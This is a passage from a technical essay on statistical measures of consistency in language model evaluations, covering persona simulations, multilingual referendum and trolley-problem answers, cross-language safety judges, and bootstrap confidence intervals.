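Other choices are possible. *ReCal error log entry #1* (2008), by the developer of the online agreement calculator ReCal, gave Krippendorff's alpha as 1 in such cases. The developer corrected this to "undefined" the following year. In the Python library scikit-learn, the function *cohen_kappa_score* returns "not a number" by default but lets the user substitute any value from −1 to 1.

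A score of 0 is defensible for multiple-choice tests in which the letters have no fixed meaning, since a model that always answers A is ignoring the question. But the data don't determine the value. Suppose a model answers A to every item but one in Resck and colleagues' test. Kappa is 1 if the model answers B to that item in all eight languages, but just below 0 if it answers B in one language and A in the other seven.

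The convention would be misleading in a safety test with refusal as a category. A model that refused every harmful request would get 0, the same score as one whose refusals in different languages were unrelated. Averaging that 0 with scores from other tests would lower the model's overall consistency score because it had behaved as intended. Reporting the score as undefined, along with the base rate, avoids both problems. The convention doesn't affect Resck and colleagues' main results, because all three models used several options.

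### Consistent answers that don't fit the user

Training towards the most common answer has a more practical risk. A model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in every language is perfectly consistent, but its answers don't reflect the information it has about the user. Resck and colleagues raise this problem and test for it.

The gains in the earlier table come from prompts that didn't specify a persona. Without one, a model may sensibly answer a question about the most popular sport differently in Spanish and Korean, and Resck and colleagues don't argue for consistency there. The experiment in which the prompt assigned one of eight nationalities is a better test of their goal. The table gives the average results for those personas and, in the last column, accuracy on the original BLEnD questions, which name a country. It covers the eight countries in the training data.

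| Model | Kappa with a persona | Answers that fit the persona | Accuracy on questions naming a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.32 → 0.41 | 42.4% → 43.2% | 62.7% → 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 → 0.47 | 49.9% → 43.1% | 69.8% → 62.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.62 → 0.66 | 58.4% → 55.9% | 72.7% → 71.1% |

All three models became more consistent, but only Qwen's answers fitted the persona more often, and the increase was slight. Llama's answers fitted it 6.8 percentage points less often, and Llama also lost cultural knowledge. Resck and colleagues suggest this happened because Llama had adapted its answers to the prompt language more than the other models had, so the training had more to override.

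They also checked whether the training had favored particular countries. The answers used as training targets leaned towards the United States, which accounted for 14.3% of Qwen's targets but only 10.2% of its original answers. After training, no country's share of any model's answers had changed by more than 1.2 points. This suggests that the training didn't add an overall American bias, but it doesn't show that individual users get suitable answers, because a model could swap the Mexican and Korean users' answers without changing either country's share.

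A gentler version of the training reduced the damage to Llama. It weighted each language's vote by the model's confidence, skipped questions where the vote was close, and used the model's second choice as the answer to avoid. After this training, 48.2% of Llama's answers fitted the persona, which recovered about three quarters of the drop from the original level. Consistency didn't change significantly.

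BLEnD links the options to countries, so a persona also determines the correct answer to many of these questions. An evaluator could therefore report how often a model gives the answer that fits the user in all eight languages. This measure would reward consistency only when the model takes the persona into account.

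## Persona consistency, graded answers and repeated runs

Researchers use "persona consistency" to mean at least three things: a persona gives similar answers each time, its answers fit the description in the prompt, or the model's own tendencies stay the same whatever persona or wording the evaluator uses. A model can succeed at one and fail at another. For example, if a prompt describes a pacifist and the model endorses a war in all ten runs, its answers are repeatable but don't fit the persona.

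| What should hold | What the evaluator compares | What agreement statistics can measure |
|---|---|---|
| A persona repeats its answers | Several runs of the same prompt | How well the runs match |
| The answers fit the description | Answers and an outside reference, such as those of the person described | The match with the reference, if there is one |
| The model's own traits stay put | Answers under different wordings or personas | How much the answers change |

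Fit is the hardest to measure because a persona's description rarely determines the answer. For example, an evaluator can't infer how a Himalayan tour guide should rate respect for authority.

A model's "trait" here means a systematic pattern in its answers, with no claim about an inner life. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. When they rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as the 150 people who answered both versions. When they reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept its answer on only 19% of the sexism items, close to the roughly 17% expected from choosing at random among six options. The scores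 also predicted behavior poorly, as models with lower sexism scores tended to use more gender-stereotyped language in reference letters.

Jung and colleagues calculated the share of unchanged answers. That measure treats a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" the same as a move from "agree" to "strongly disagree".

### Coefficients for graded answers

Three common coefficients take the size of a change into account. *Weighted kappa* usually does so by squaring the difference between two answers, so a change of two points counts four times as much as a change of one:

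weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between paired answers) / (average squared difference expected from unrelated answers)

If the answers under two variants are unrelated, their expected squared difference is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference between their averages.

*Ordinal alpha* is the version of Krippendorff's alpha for ordered categories:

ordinal alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected from the pooled answers)

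Disagreement is again an average of squared distances, but the distance between two grades depends on how many answers lie between them. The evaluator counts all the answers from one grade to the other, including both, then subtracts half of the answers in those two grades. If 100 answers are spread 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 over five grades, the distance from 1 to 2 is 15 and the distance from 3 to 4 is 30. This way, the evaluator doesn't have to assume that the steps on the scale are equally large.

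The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance that lies between items or personas:

intraclass correlation = (variance between personas) / (variance between personas + variance within personas)

With k runs per persona, an evaluator can estimate it as

(MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

MSW is the variance among a persona's runs, averaged across personas, and MSB is k times the variance of the persona averages. Subtracting MSW in the numerator removes the part of the variance between persona averages that run-to-run noise would produce.

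### How a constant shift can disappear

Researchers often use Pearson correlation to compare graded answers, but it is unaffected by a constant shift between them. If a model rates four statements 1, 2, 3 and 4 in English and 2, 3, 4 and 5 in Swahili, the correlation is perfect even though every answer has changed.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
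| Weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.73 |
| Intraclass correlation, as defined above | 0.74 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 |

A correlation would therefore still be 1 if a model judged every action more leniently by the same amount in one language. Some versions of the intraclass correlation also miss this kind of shift. One of them, ICC(3,1), removes differences between the variants' averages before calculating the noise, so it would be 1 here too.

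*PTCBENCH* (2026), a test of whether models keep the same personality scores in different situations, uses that version. For GPT-4o-mini, the intraclass correlation was 0.67 for a single assessment and 0.91 for the average of several. Averaging five assessments would be enough to raise the correlation that much. The higher figure is appropriate only if whoever uses the model also averages its answers.

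The choice between correlation and a stricter measure can affect comparisons of personas, too. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared personas' answers to a personality questionnaire with their choices in 30 scenarios and their answers to 18 open questions. For 75 public figures and fictional characters, the average correlation between the questionnaire and the open answers was 0.71. Lin's concordance coefficient, which has the same formula as weighted kappa with squared differences, was 0.59 because the two sets of scores differed in level and spread.

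The researchers also ranked several ways of describing a persona to the model. For open-ended answers by personas based on one set of chat logs, correlation and concordance disagreed on the order of as many pairs of methods as they agreed on, though both ranked a full profile above the raw conversation. A good score on either measure shows that the model's self-description matches its behavior, but not that the persona resembles a real person.

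### Spread takes the place of the base rate

For yes-or-no behavior, chance-corrected agreement is the share of variance that lies between items, so it falls when nearly all answers are the same. The intraclass correlation is the corresponding share for graded answers, and it falls when the personas give similar answers.

Suppose the variance within each persona is 0.1. If the variance between personas is 0.9, the intraclass correlation is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90. If the variance between personas is also 0.1, the correlation is 0.50. Two runs of one persona typically differ by the same amount in both cases. An evaluator could therefore raise the score by replacing ten similar office-worker personas with a more varied group, even if the new personas were no more stable.

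In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to play 1,000 personas, each based on a real participant in the European Social Survey, and put 15 survey questions to each persona three times. The table covers three of the questions. Its variances are relative to the variance of the real participants' answers to the same question.

| Question | Variance within personas | Total variance | Intraclass correlation | Pairs of runs with identical answers |
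|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | 0.045 | 0.128 | 0.645 | 92.1% |
| Religiosity | 0.046 | 0.656 | 0.930 | 51.9% |
| Whether children should learn obedience | 0.186 | 1.467 | 0.873 | 80.4% |

Interest in politics has the lowest intraclass correlation of all 15 questions but the highest share of identical answers. In the main study, GPT-5-mini made 88.6% of its personas "quite interested", so answers differed little between personas. Obedience had four times as much variance within personas, but its intraclass correlation was higher because the personas differed far more. The share of identical answers isn't a neutral alternative, since it also depends on the number of options, which is eleven for religiosity and four for interest in politics.

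Researchers can build a wide spread into an experiment, as *Stable Personas* (2026) did by using personas that expressed a characteristic at deliberately different intensities. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports, and fluctuation between conversations accounted for 6.8%. If the personas had been half as far apart and fluctuated just as much, the assigned persona would have accounted for only about 75%.

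The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) measured language features in three samples from each persona. The average intraclass correlation was 0.505 for Qwen3-4B and 0.166 for MiniMax-M2-Her. The paper calls Qwen3-4B the most consistent model, but the coefficient alone can't show whether samples from the same persona varied less or the personas differed more from one another. Reporting the variance within personas alongside the coefficient would distinguish the two.

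A score near 1 is also not always the goal, because a simulated person who behaved identically at work and at a party would be more consistent than most real people. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) cites research on people in which intraclass correlations for the expression of broad personality traits were typically between 0.20 and 0.40. Those studies compared people's behavior across situations, not their answers to one repeated question.

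### Personas that determine too much

Repeatable answers may still match the described person poorly. In their main study, Suchecki and Florès created 14,000 personas from survey participants in 28 countries. Each prompt listed 31 facts about one participant, including country, age, health and 21 personal values, but none of that person's answers to the 15 test questions. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much of the variation in answers the 31 facts could predict.

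| Source of the answers | Variance predicted by the persona | Remaining variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The persona therefore produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. A person who cares about nature may or may not feel responsible for climate change, but in the models' answers, the first tended to determine the second. Caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about responsibility, compared with 25% in people's.

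Across repeated runs, GPT-5-mini's average intraclass correlation was 0.825, and its variance within personas was 0.098. This variance is about two thirds of the 0.147 that the persona didn't predict, so most of the unpredicted variance could be run-to-run noise. It is also only 12% of the corresponding human variance of 0.808, so rerunning the model doesn't reproduce the differences between people who share a profile.

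At the individual level, the models' answers correlated weakly with those of the matched participants, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression trained on human answers reached 0.44 from the same facts. Suchecki and Florès conclude that their results don't support using such personas as digital twins of individuals.

The size of the effect may depend on the prompt, which always listed the personal values last, just before the question. That position could have given them extra weight, and the researchers didn't test a different order. In a separate experiment, withholding the three most influential facts for each question removed about half of the variation that the persona explained, so the models clearly used those facts.

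Over-determination makes fit harder to interpret. A model that turns every description into a stereotype would score very well if evaluators checked only whether its answers suit the description. It would also score well on repeated runs, because exaggerated differences between personas raise the intraclass correlation.

### Better agreement with individuals, worse fit to the population

In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) compared agreement at several levels. They gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party identification of 340 participants in a US survey. The models predicted each person's answers to two questions, one on whether vaccines are safe (five grades) and one on confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety (three grades).

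Over ten runs of the same prompt, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.600 to 0.984, depending on the model and the question. On vaccine safety it was 0.970 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.600 for GPT-5.4-mini. Part of this gap arises because GPT-5.4-mini's predictions varied less from person to person. It placed all 340 people in the two "agree" grades, and its predictions had about a quarter of the variance of the real answers, while Claude's had 1.64 times the variance of the real answers. If alpha is read as a share of variance, run-to-run noise was about 0.11 of the human variance for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.05 for Claude. This rough estimate suggests that GPT-5.4-mini was about twice as noisy as Claude, even though its alpha was thirteen times as far from a perfect 1 (0.40 compared with 0.03).

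Claude's predictions were very stable and often wrong. It predicted that 34% of the participants would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did. Its average error was 0.97 grades, compared with 0.70 for a conventional statistical model that used the same six facts.

Huang and Lee then varied where party identification appeared in the prompt and whether the profile was a casual description or a formal record. They measured agreement with the real participants by weighted kappa. Kappa was higher in 23 of 24 comparisons, but only seven of these gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Putting party identification first in a formal prompt raised kappa for confidence in federal oversight by 0.180 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.134 for Claude and 0.073 for Gemini 3 Flash.

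In eight of the 23 comparisons, however, the average squared error had risen slightly. Kappa could rise anyway because it depends on the ratio of this error to the error expected from unrelated answers. Suppose the average squared error is 1.0 and the expected error is 1.5, so kappa is 0.33. If a new prompt spreads the predictions out, the average squared error might rise to 1.1 and the expected error to 2.0. Kappa is then 0.45, although the predictions are further from the real answers.

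Fit to the population is a separate measure because it depends only on how many people give each answer, not on who gives it. Huang and Lee measured it by the Wasserstein distance, the average number of grades the predictions would have to move to reproduce the real distribution. Averaged over the positions of party identification, the formal prompts raised Claude's kappa for confidence in federal oversight by 0.046 but also increased this distance by 0.036 grades. The formal prompts reduced the distance for the other two models.

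That result was an exception within the study. Of the 17 comparisons with a clear change in distance, 15 were improvements, and the other two both involved Claude and the same question. But the exception recurred with two other formal wordings and when the researchers used one random run per person. A company that chose a prompt by kappa alone could get a less accurate picture of public opinion.

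### Fifty questions for one persona

Both survey studies put each question to the model separately, so they couldn't detect contradictions within a conversation. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) designed *PICON* to find them. An automated interviewer asks a persona ten questions about topics such as age, work and family, continues with forty questions that build on earlier answers, and then repeats the first ten. The researchers tested ten personas from each of eight systems, along with 63 people.

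One simulated person named a spouse, later said the person with that name had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on the marriage certificate. Agreement coefficients can't detect this contradiction because the statements answer different questions. *PICON* uses a language model to compare each answer with everything the persona has said before.

A persona can avoid contradictions by saying very little. In one system, Consistent LLM, 96% of answers were free of contradictions, slightly more than the 94% for people. But it gave a substantive answer only 20% of the time, compared with 86% for people. Kim and colleagues combine the two rates by their harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low, and get 0.31 for Consistent LLM and 0.90 for people. Counting refusals separately in a test of opinions solves the same problem.

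The repeated questions measure whether a persona answers consistently. Within a conversation, the model can still see its earlier answers, and most systems did about as well as people or better. People lost points for replies such as "I already answered that", which the automated judge counted as inconsistent.

Kim and colleagues asked the same ten questions again in a new conversation, and the share of matching answers ranged from 0.31 to 0.92 across systems. When they turned off random sampling and shuffled the questions, Consistent LLM's score fell from 0.31 to 0.15, so the order of the questions can change a persona's answers even without sampling noise.

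These shares include chance matches, which are common for questions such as whether a person has children and rare for birth years, so they aren't comparable with scores from a different set of questions. Small differences also mean little with only ten personas per system. The study is better evidence of large failures, such as a birth year that changed from 1999 to 1944.

### Repeated runs as a noise floor

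A model's answer can change between two runs of the same prompt, so when it changes after a rewording, the wording may not be the cause. Repeated runs of one prompt measure this *noise floor*. In the Reddit study, trivial edits changed hardly more verdicts than repeated runs did.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) made the comparison part of their measure in *JudgeSense*, a test of 25 models that judge other models' output. Each judge received every item four times, twice under each of two wordings. The cost of rewording is

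effect of wording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeated runs

When rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, Llama3-8B gave the same rating across prompt wordings on 66.8% of items, and one of two DeepSeek-V4-Flash entries did so on 62.8%. Llama3-8B always gave identical ratings when a prompt was repeated, so the wording caused all of its changes. The DeepSeek judge gave the same rating in only 63.0% of repeated runs, so the estimated effect of wording was 0.2 percentage points. Without repeated runs, the two judges would have seemed about equally sensitive to wording. Across all judges with stable repeats, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18 percentage points on coherence and 3 to 6 points on the other three tasks.

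DeepSeek's ratings may still be sensitive to wording despite this result, because noise can hide the effect. Suppose a judge answers "yes" to an item with probability p under one wording and q under the other. Agreement between repeats of the same wording, averaged over the two wordings, is then higher than agreement between wordings by (p − q)². The gap is 100 percentage points if the new wording moves the probability from 0 to 1, but only 4 points if the probability moves from 0.4 to 0.6.

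Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the difference when agreement between repeats is below 90%. They adopted the rule after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered that agreement to 86.4% and hid the whole effect. For a noisy model, an evaluator can run each wording many times and compare the answer frequencies, which would reveal the change from 0.4 to 0.6.

With random sampling turned off, a model that is almost undecided may give the same answer on every run and then switch after a trivial edit to the prompt. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which studies paraphrases without random sampling, describes its approach as complementary to repeated sampling and not directly comparable with it.

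The scoring method can also make a model's behavior appear to change. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found that much of their sensitivity to prompts came from rigid scoring, which missed correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Scores varied much less when a language model judged the answers. But a judge can add its own noise and sensitivity to wording, as the coherence ratings show.

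Repeated runs from a single day may underestimate the noise in comparisons between results from different months. Huang and Lee reran some of their prompts one to two months later and found that the benefit of the formal prompt for GPT-5.4-mini's predictions about federal oversight had grown from 0.057 to 0.125 in weighted kappa. They couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or the runs had just varied. Collecting all variants in the same period, in mixed order, reduces this risk.

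To attribute a change in a model's answers to a specific feature of the prompt, an evaluator also needs to measure how much ordinary paraphrasing changes them. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested edits to medical cases, such as making the patient sound uncertain, and took ten samples per prompt. Some effects were larger than the noise between repeated runs but no larger than the effect of ordinary paraphrasing. Those edits did change the answers, but perhaps only because they changed the wording. Likewise, if changing a persona's occupation alters a model's advice, the evaluator should check whether describing the original occupation in other words alters it just as often.

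## Published findings that change with the measure

Few evaluations report both a raw and a chance-corrected consistency score, but readers can often estimate the corrected score from the published answer frequencies. Ranking the models by this estimate can change their order. The new order is less reliable when the test has few questions, which is common.

### Swiss referenda in four languages

Before each federal referendum, Swiss voters receive an official booklet in German, French, Italian or Romansh. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave language models text from these booklets for 48 referenda and told them to answer yes or no. In the main condition, the prompts contained only the booklet's short summary, and random sampling was off. The title and date of each vote stayed in German in all four versions, which may have made the answers slightly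 more alike across languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German prompts, which left eight models to compare.

Barmettler measured consistency with the unanimity rate, the share of votes on which a model gave the same answer in all four languages. Qwen and Grok tied at 83.3%, but Qwen answered yes about half the time, while Grok did so 6% to 17% of the time, depending on the language. In German, Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change rather than a political leaning.

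The paper doesn't correct these scores for chance. The last two columns of the table are new calculations from the paper's published rates. Chance unanimity is the product of a model's four yes rates plus the product of its four no rates. For Grok, the product of the no rates is 0.94 × 0.83 × 0.90 × 0.87 = 0.61, and the product of the yes rates is close to zero.

| Model | Same answer in all languages | Yes rate, lowest to highest | Chance unanimity | Corrected score |
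|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 46–48% | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 46–50% | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45–52% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6–17% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54–60% | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Command A | 77.1% | 40–54% | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 54–94% | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17–82% | 0.09 | 0.45 |

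After chance correction, Grok drops from joint third with Qwen to sixth, behind DeepSeek and Command A, and the other models keep their order. The drop depends on how the correction estimates chance unanimity. If it treated yes and no as equally likely, as the S index does, chance unanimity would be 0.125 for every model, and Grok and Qwen would still be tied. Pooling the yes rates over the four languages leaves Grok at 0.57 and Qwen at 0.81.

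The two models can also be compared without a chance formula, by taking the questions that got a yes in at least one language and finding the share that got a yes in every language. Grok answered yes to only three questions in German, so at most three of its 40 unanimous votes were yes votes. Its other eight votes were mixed, so its share is at most 3 in 11. Qwen gave about 92 yes answers. Its eight mixed votes account for at most 24 of these, so at least 17 of its votes were unanimously yes, and its share is at least 17 in 25.

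Switching languages changes the answer equally often with either model, but the chance correction shows that Grok's rare yes votes depend heavily on the language of the question.

### What the dropped refusals hide

The published percentages all match whole numbers of votes out of 48. Grok and Qwen were unanimous on 40, DeepSeek on 39 and Command A on 37, so Grok's raw lead over DeepSeek was one vote.

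When a model refused in one language, Barmettler compared only its remaining answers. Fewer answers are more likely to be unanimous by chance, but this matters little for most of the models. In German, Qwen refused one question and DeepSeek refused two. Grok refused fewer than 9% of questions in any language in this condition, and allowing for those refusals would lower its corrected score slightly.

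Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, or about 20. On those, only three answers had to match, so the probability that they would all match by chance was 0.43 instead of 0.09. Averaged over all 48 votes, that probability was 0.23, which lowers Mistral's corrected score from 0.45 to 0.35.

A bigger problem with the raw score is that it can count a vote as consistent even when the model refused to answer in one of the languages. Mistral gave about 28 usable answers in Romansh, 23 yes and 5 no, but it said yes to only eight questions in German. At most 13 votes, eight yes and five no, can therefore have the same answer in all four languages. Mistral must have refused to answer in Romansh on at least 11 of the 24 votes that count as consistent. If a refusal counted as a separate answer, Mistral's consistency would be at most 27% instead of 50%. It would rank last either way, but the lower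 score would give a Romansh speaker a much worse impression of it.

### Trolley problems in five wordings

In an older study, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues published raw and corrected scores side by side. They asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, for example a boy or an elderly man. To check whether the wording mattered, they wrote five paraphrases of the prompt and tested Llama 3 8B and 70B in 14 languages, including Khmer, Yoruba and Uyghur.

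The paper describes the answers as "relatively consistent". At least four of the five paraphrases got the same answer on 75.9% of the dilemmas, and pairs of paraphrases got matching answers 81% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.56, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but below the 0.67 threshold that some authorities recommend.

The 81% and the 0.56 imply chance agreement of about 0.57, which corresponds to a split of roughly 68 to 32 between two possible answers. Unrelated answers with that split would pass the four-out-of-five test on 53% of the dilemmas, so 75.9% is less impressive than it looks. Jin and colleagues also report that consistency is higher when only three of five paraphrases have to agree. But at least three of any five yes-or-no answers always agree, so this test can fail only when some answers are unusable.

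If every answer was usable, the two raw figures imply that about 65% of the dilemmas were unanimous, 11% split four to one and 24% split three to two. Coin flips would also produce twice as many three-to-two splits as four-to-one splits, so the models may have answered about three fifths of the dilemmas the same way every time and the rest more or less at random. The random answers may come mostly from certain languages or from the smaller model, which was less consistent.

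On this reading, "relatively consistent" describes most of the dilemmas but not the average one. The study's main results are percentages over hundreds of dilemmas, such as how often a model spares the younger person, so random flips partly cancel out. The kappa of 0.56 is a better guide to how much a model's answer to one particular dilemma may change.

In the Reddit study, the raw and corrected scores for different structured instructions (67.6% and 0.55) both show that the instructions affect the verdict. The two scores differ less than in the trolley study, partly because van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose dilemmas for this test so that GPT-4.1's original verdicts were spread evenly over four categories, which kept chance agreement low. When they added a third condition, in which the models gave free-form advice, only 35.7% of verdicts matched across all three.

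### Safety judges that change their minds in translation

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether model judges label a response the same way after translation. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 requests for things like financial advice or a hiring decision, and 56 requests about violence and other overt harms. The researchers translated the requests and responses from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judges then decided, among other things, whether each response was safe and whether it was a refusal.

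The table gives each judge's agreement with itself across the six languages.

| Judge | "Safe", advice: raw agreement | "Safe", advice: alpha | "Refusal", violence: raw agreement | "Refusal", violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 93.7% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 96.2% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | 99.4% | 0.99 |
| Command A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 96.0% | 0.91 |
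| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | 98.4% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | undefined | 96.1% | 0.91 |

For the safety of advice, Haiku has the lowest raw agreement but the highest alpha. It labeled most of the English responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, but it labeled many others safe. Its scores imply a split of about 60 to 40 between the two labels, while Command A's imply that it used its rarer label in fewer than 1% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, which judged its own responses, gave them all the same label.

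Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that raw agreement can substantially overestimate a judge's consistency. This warning is fair for Command A, whose few exceptions to its usual verdict hardly ever recurred in another language. But alpha would be a poor guide for choosing a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the language. Haiku's verdicts on the same advice differed between two languages a fifth of the time, more often than any other judge's.

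For refusals in the violence set, the choice of measure makes no difference. All six judges score high on both measures and rank in the same order, apart from a tie in alpha. Refusals and other responses were both common in this set, so chance agreement was only about 50%, and every judge was far above it.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* found the same for agreement between two judges. For 97.9% of 2,376 responses, they agreed on whether Gemini had refused, with a kappa of 0.955. Their kappa for whether a response was unsafe compliance was only 0.471. The first judge found unsafe compliance in 6.4% of responses and the second in 17.4%. With rates that far apart, kappa can't exceed 0.49, so the second judge must have flagged nearly everything the first did. The judges apparently ranked the responses similarly but used different thresholds. The researchers chose refusal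 as the main study's primary outcome.

Whether labels appear consistent sometimes depends on which chance correction the evaluator uses. *DeflectBench* (2026) tests whether models produce fallacious arguments. Kappa for the label recording whether a response contains any fallacy was 0.91 on Claude's responses, about half of which contained one, but 0.32 on DeepSeek's and 0.28 on Grok's, more than 99% of which did. AC1 was above 0.95 for both DeepSeek and Grok. Low disagreement rates support the high AC1 values, but with so few fallacy-free responses, they can't show that the same responses would be labeled fallacy-free each time.

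### Resampling whole questions

A reversal like the one between Grok and Qwen could be an accident of the questions in the test. To find out, an evaluator can use the *bootstrap*, which estimates how much a score would vary with a different set of questions:

1. Draw questions at random from the test, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original. Some questions will appear twice or more and others not at all.
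2. Keep all the variants and repeated runs of each drawn question together, and recalculate everything, including chance agreement.
3. Repeat this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores is the confidence interval.

To compare two models, the evaluator scores both on the same questions in each draw and records the difference. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes 0, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions.

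Resampling should use the base question as its unit, because answers to variants of one question resemble each other. The Swiss test has 48 questions in four languages, but its 192 answers carry much less information than answers to 192 unrelated questions would. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.8, the uncertainty in the overall yes rate is √(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.8, times what it would be if the answers were independent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' 300 requests for advice come from only 50 originals, each with five versions adapted to other countries, so an evaluator should resample the 50 originals, not the 300 requests or their translations.

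On the refusal labels for that advice, Gemini and Command A had nearly identical raw agreement (99.88% and 99.89%), but Gemini's alpha was 0.86 and Command A's was 0.00. Command A's figures are exactly what a judge would get by using the label "refusal" once in 1,800 judgments. Gemini's figures fit a judge that used it once for one response and in all six languages for another. The whole difference in alpha may therefore come from that second response alone. About 36% of bootstrap samples of the 50 originals would leave it out, and Gemini's alpha would then be close to 0 or undefined.

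A full bootstrap of the Swiss results requires the individual answers, which Barmettler has published, but the summary figures allow a rough estimate. For 40 unanimous votes out of 48, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 91%. With the chance levels held fixed, that corresponds to corrected scores between 0.24 and 0.78 for Grok and between 0.66 and 0.90 for Qwen. Grok's interval is much wider because its chance level is higher, so one more unanimous vote would raise its score by 0.05, compared with 0.02 for Qwen.

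The intervals overlap, so the 48 votes don't firmly establish that Grok would be less consistent than Qwen, after correction, on other ballot questions. The evidence that it would be less consistent than DeepSeek or Command A is weaker still. GPT-5.4's lead over Llama (47 unanimous votes against 28) is too large to be due to chance, and it holds under both measures. The 48 votes are all but two of the federal referenda in a five-year period, the two that Barmettler excluded. The choice of questions adds no uncertainty to a claim about those referenda alone.

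### Rankings that the data could not support

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) used the bootstrap to reanalyze a published ranking from a 2021 experiment. The experiment compared 52 image-recognition networks with people by error consistency, which is kappa calculated on whether each answer is right or wrong. People and networks had sorted distorted photographs into 16 classes. There were 17 kinds of distortion, most of them at several strengths, with 160 to 640 images for each.

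The main result, that people's errors resembled other people's errors more than any network's did, still held. But every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbors in the ranking, so the experiment couldn't distinguish neighboring networks. Klein and colleagues also re-ranked the networks in each of 10,000 bootstrap samples. The rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.88, which they describe as an 88% chance. But tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, so about 94% of pairs kept their order on average. The overall order was therefore fairly stable.

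Klein and colleagues found the same problem in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by their error consistency with people. One network was clearly the best, but any of the other nine in the top ten could have been second. Brain-Score doesn't store the networks' individual answers, so the researchers had to estimate the confidence intervals by simulation.

The simulation interprets kappa as the share of answers that one classifier copies from another. Suppose the second classifier copies the first one's answer on a share c of the items and otherwise answers independently with the same frequencies. If e is the agreement expected by chance, observed agreement is c + (1 − c) × e. Subtracting e and dividing by 1 − e gives kappa, which equals c. For two wordings of a prompt, kappa would be 0.45 if the model repeated its first answer on 45% of the items and drew a fresh one on the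 rest. When the frequencies differ, kappa equals c multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch.

Klein and colleagues used this model to find out how many items a study needs. With a true value of 0.5 and 400 items, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide. Interval widths shrink roughly with the square root of the number of items, so 48 items would give an interval nearly 0.6 wide. With few items and accuracy close to 0 or 100%, the estimates were also too low on average, because error consistency is 0 whenever one classifier makes no mistakes.

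They recommend at least 1,000 items per classifier, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. For refusals, the equivalent is a test in which neither refusing nor complying is rare. Few of the consistency tests of language models come close to 1,000 base questions, although many have thousands of answers.

However, checking whether intervals overlap is a conservative test. If two models do poorly on the same questions, their scores rise and fall together from sample to sample, and the difference between them can be estimated much more precisely than either score. Comparing the models on the same bootstrap samples accounts for this.

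### Differences that are larger than the noise

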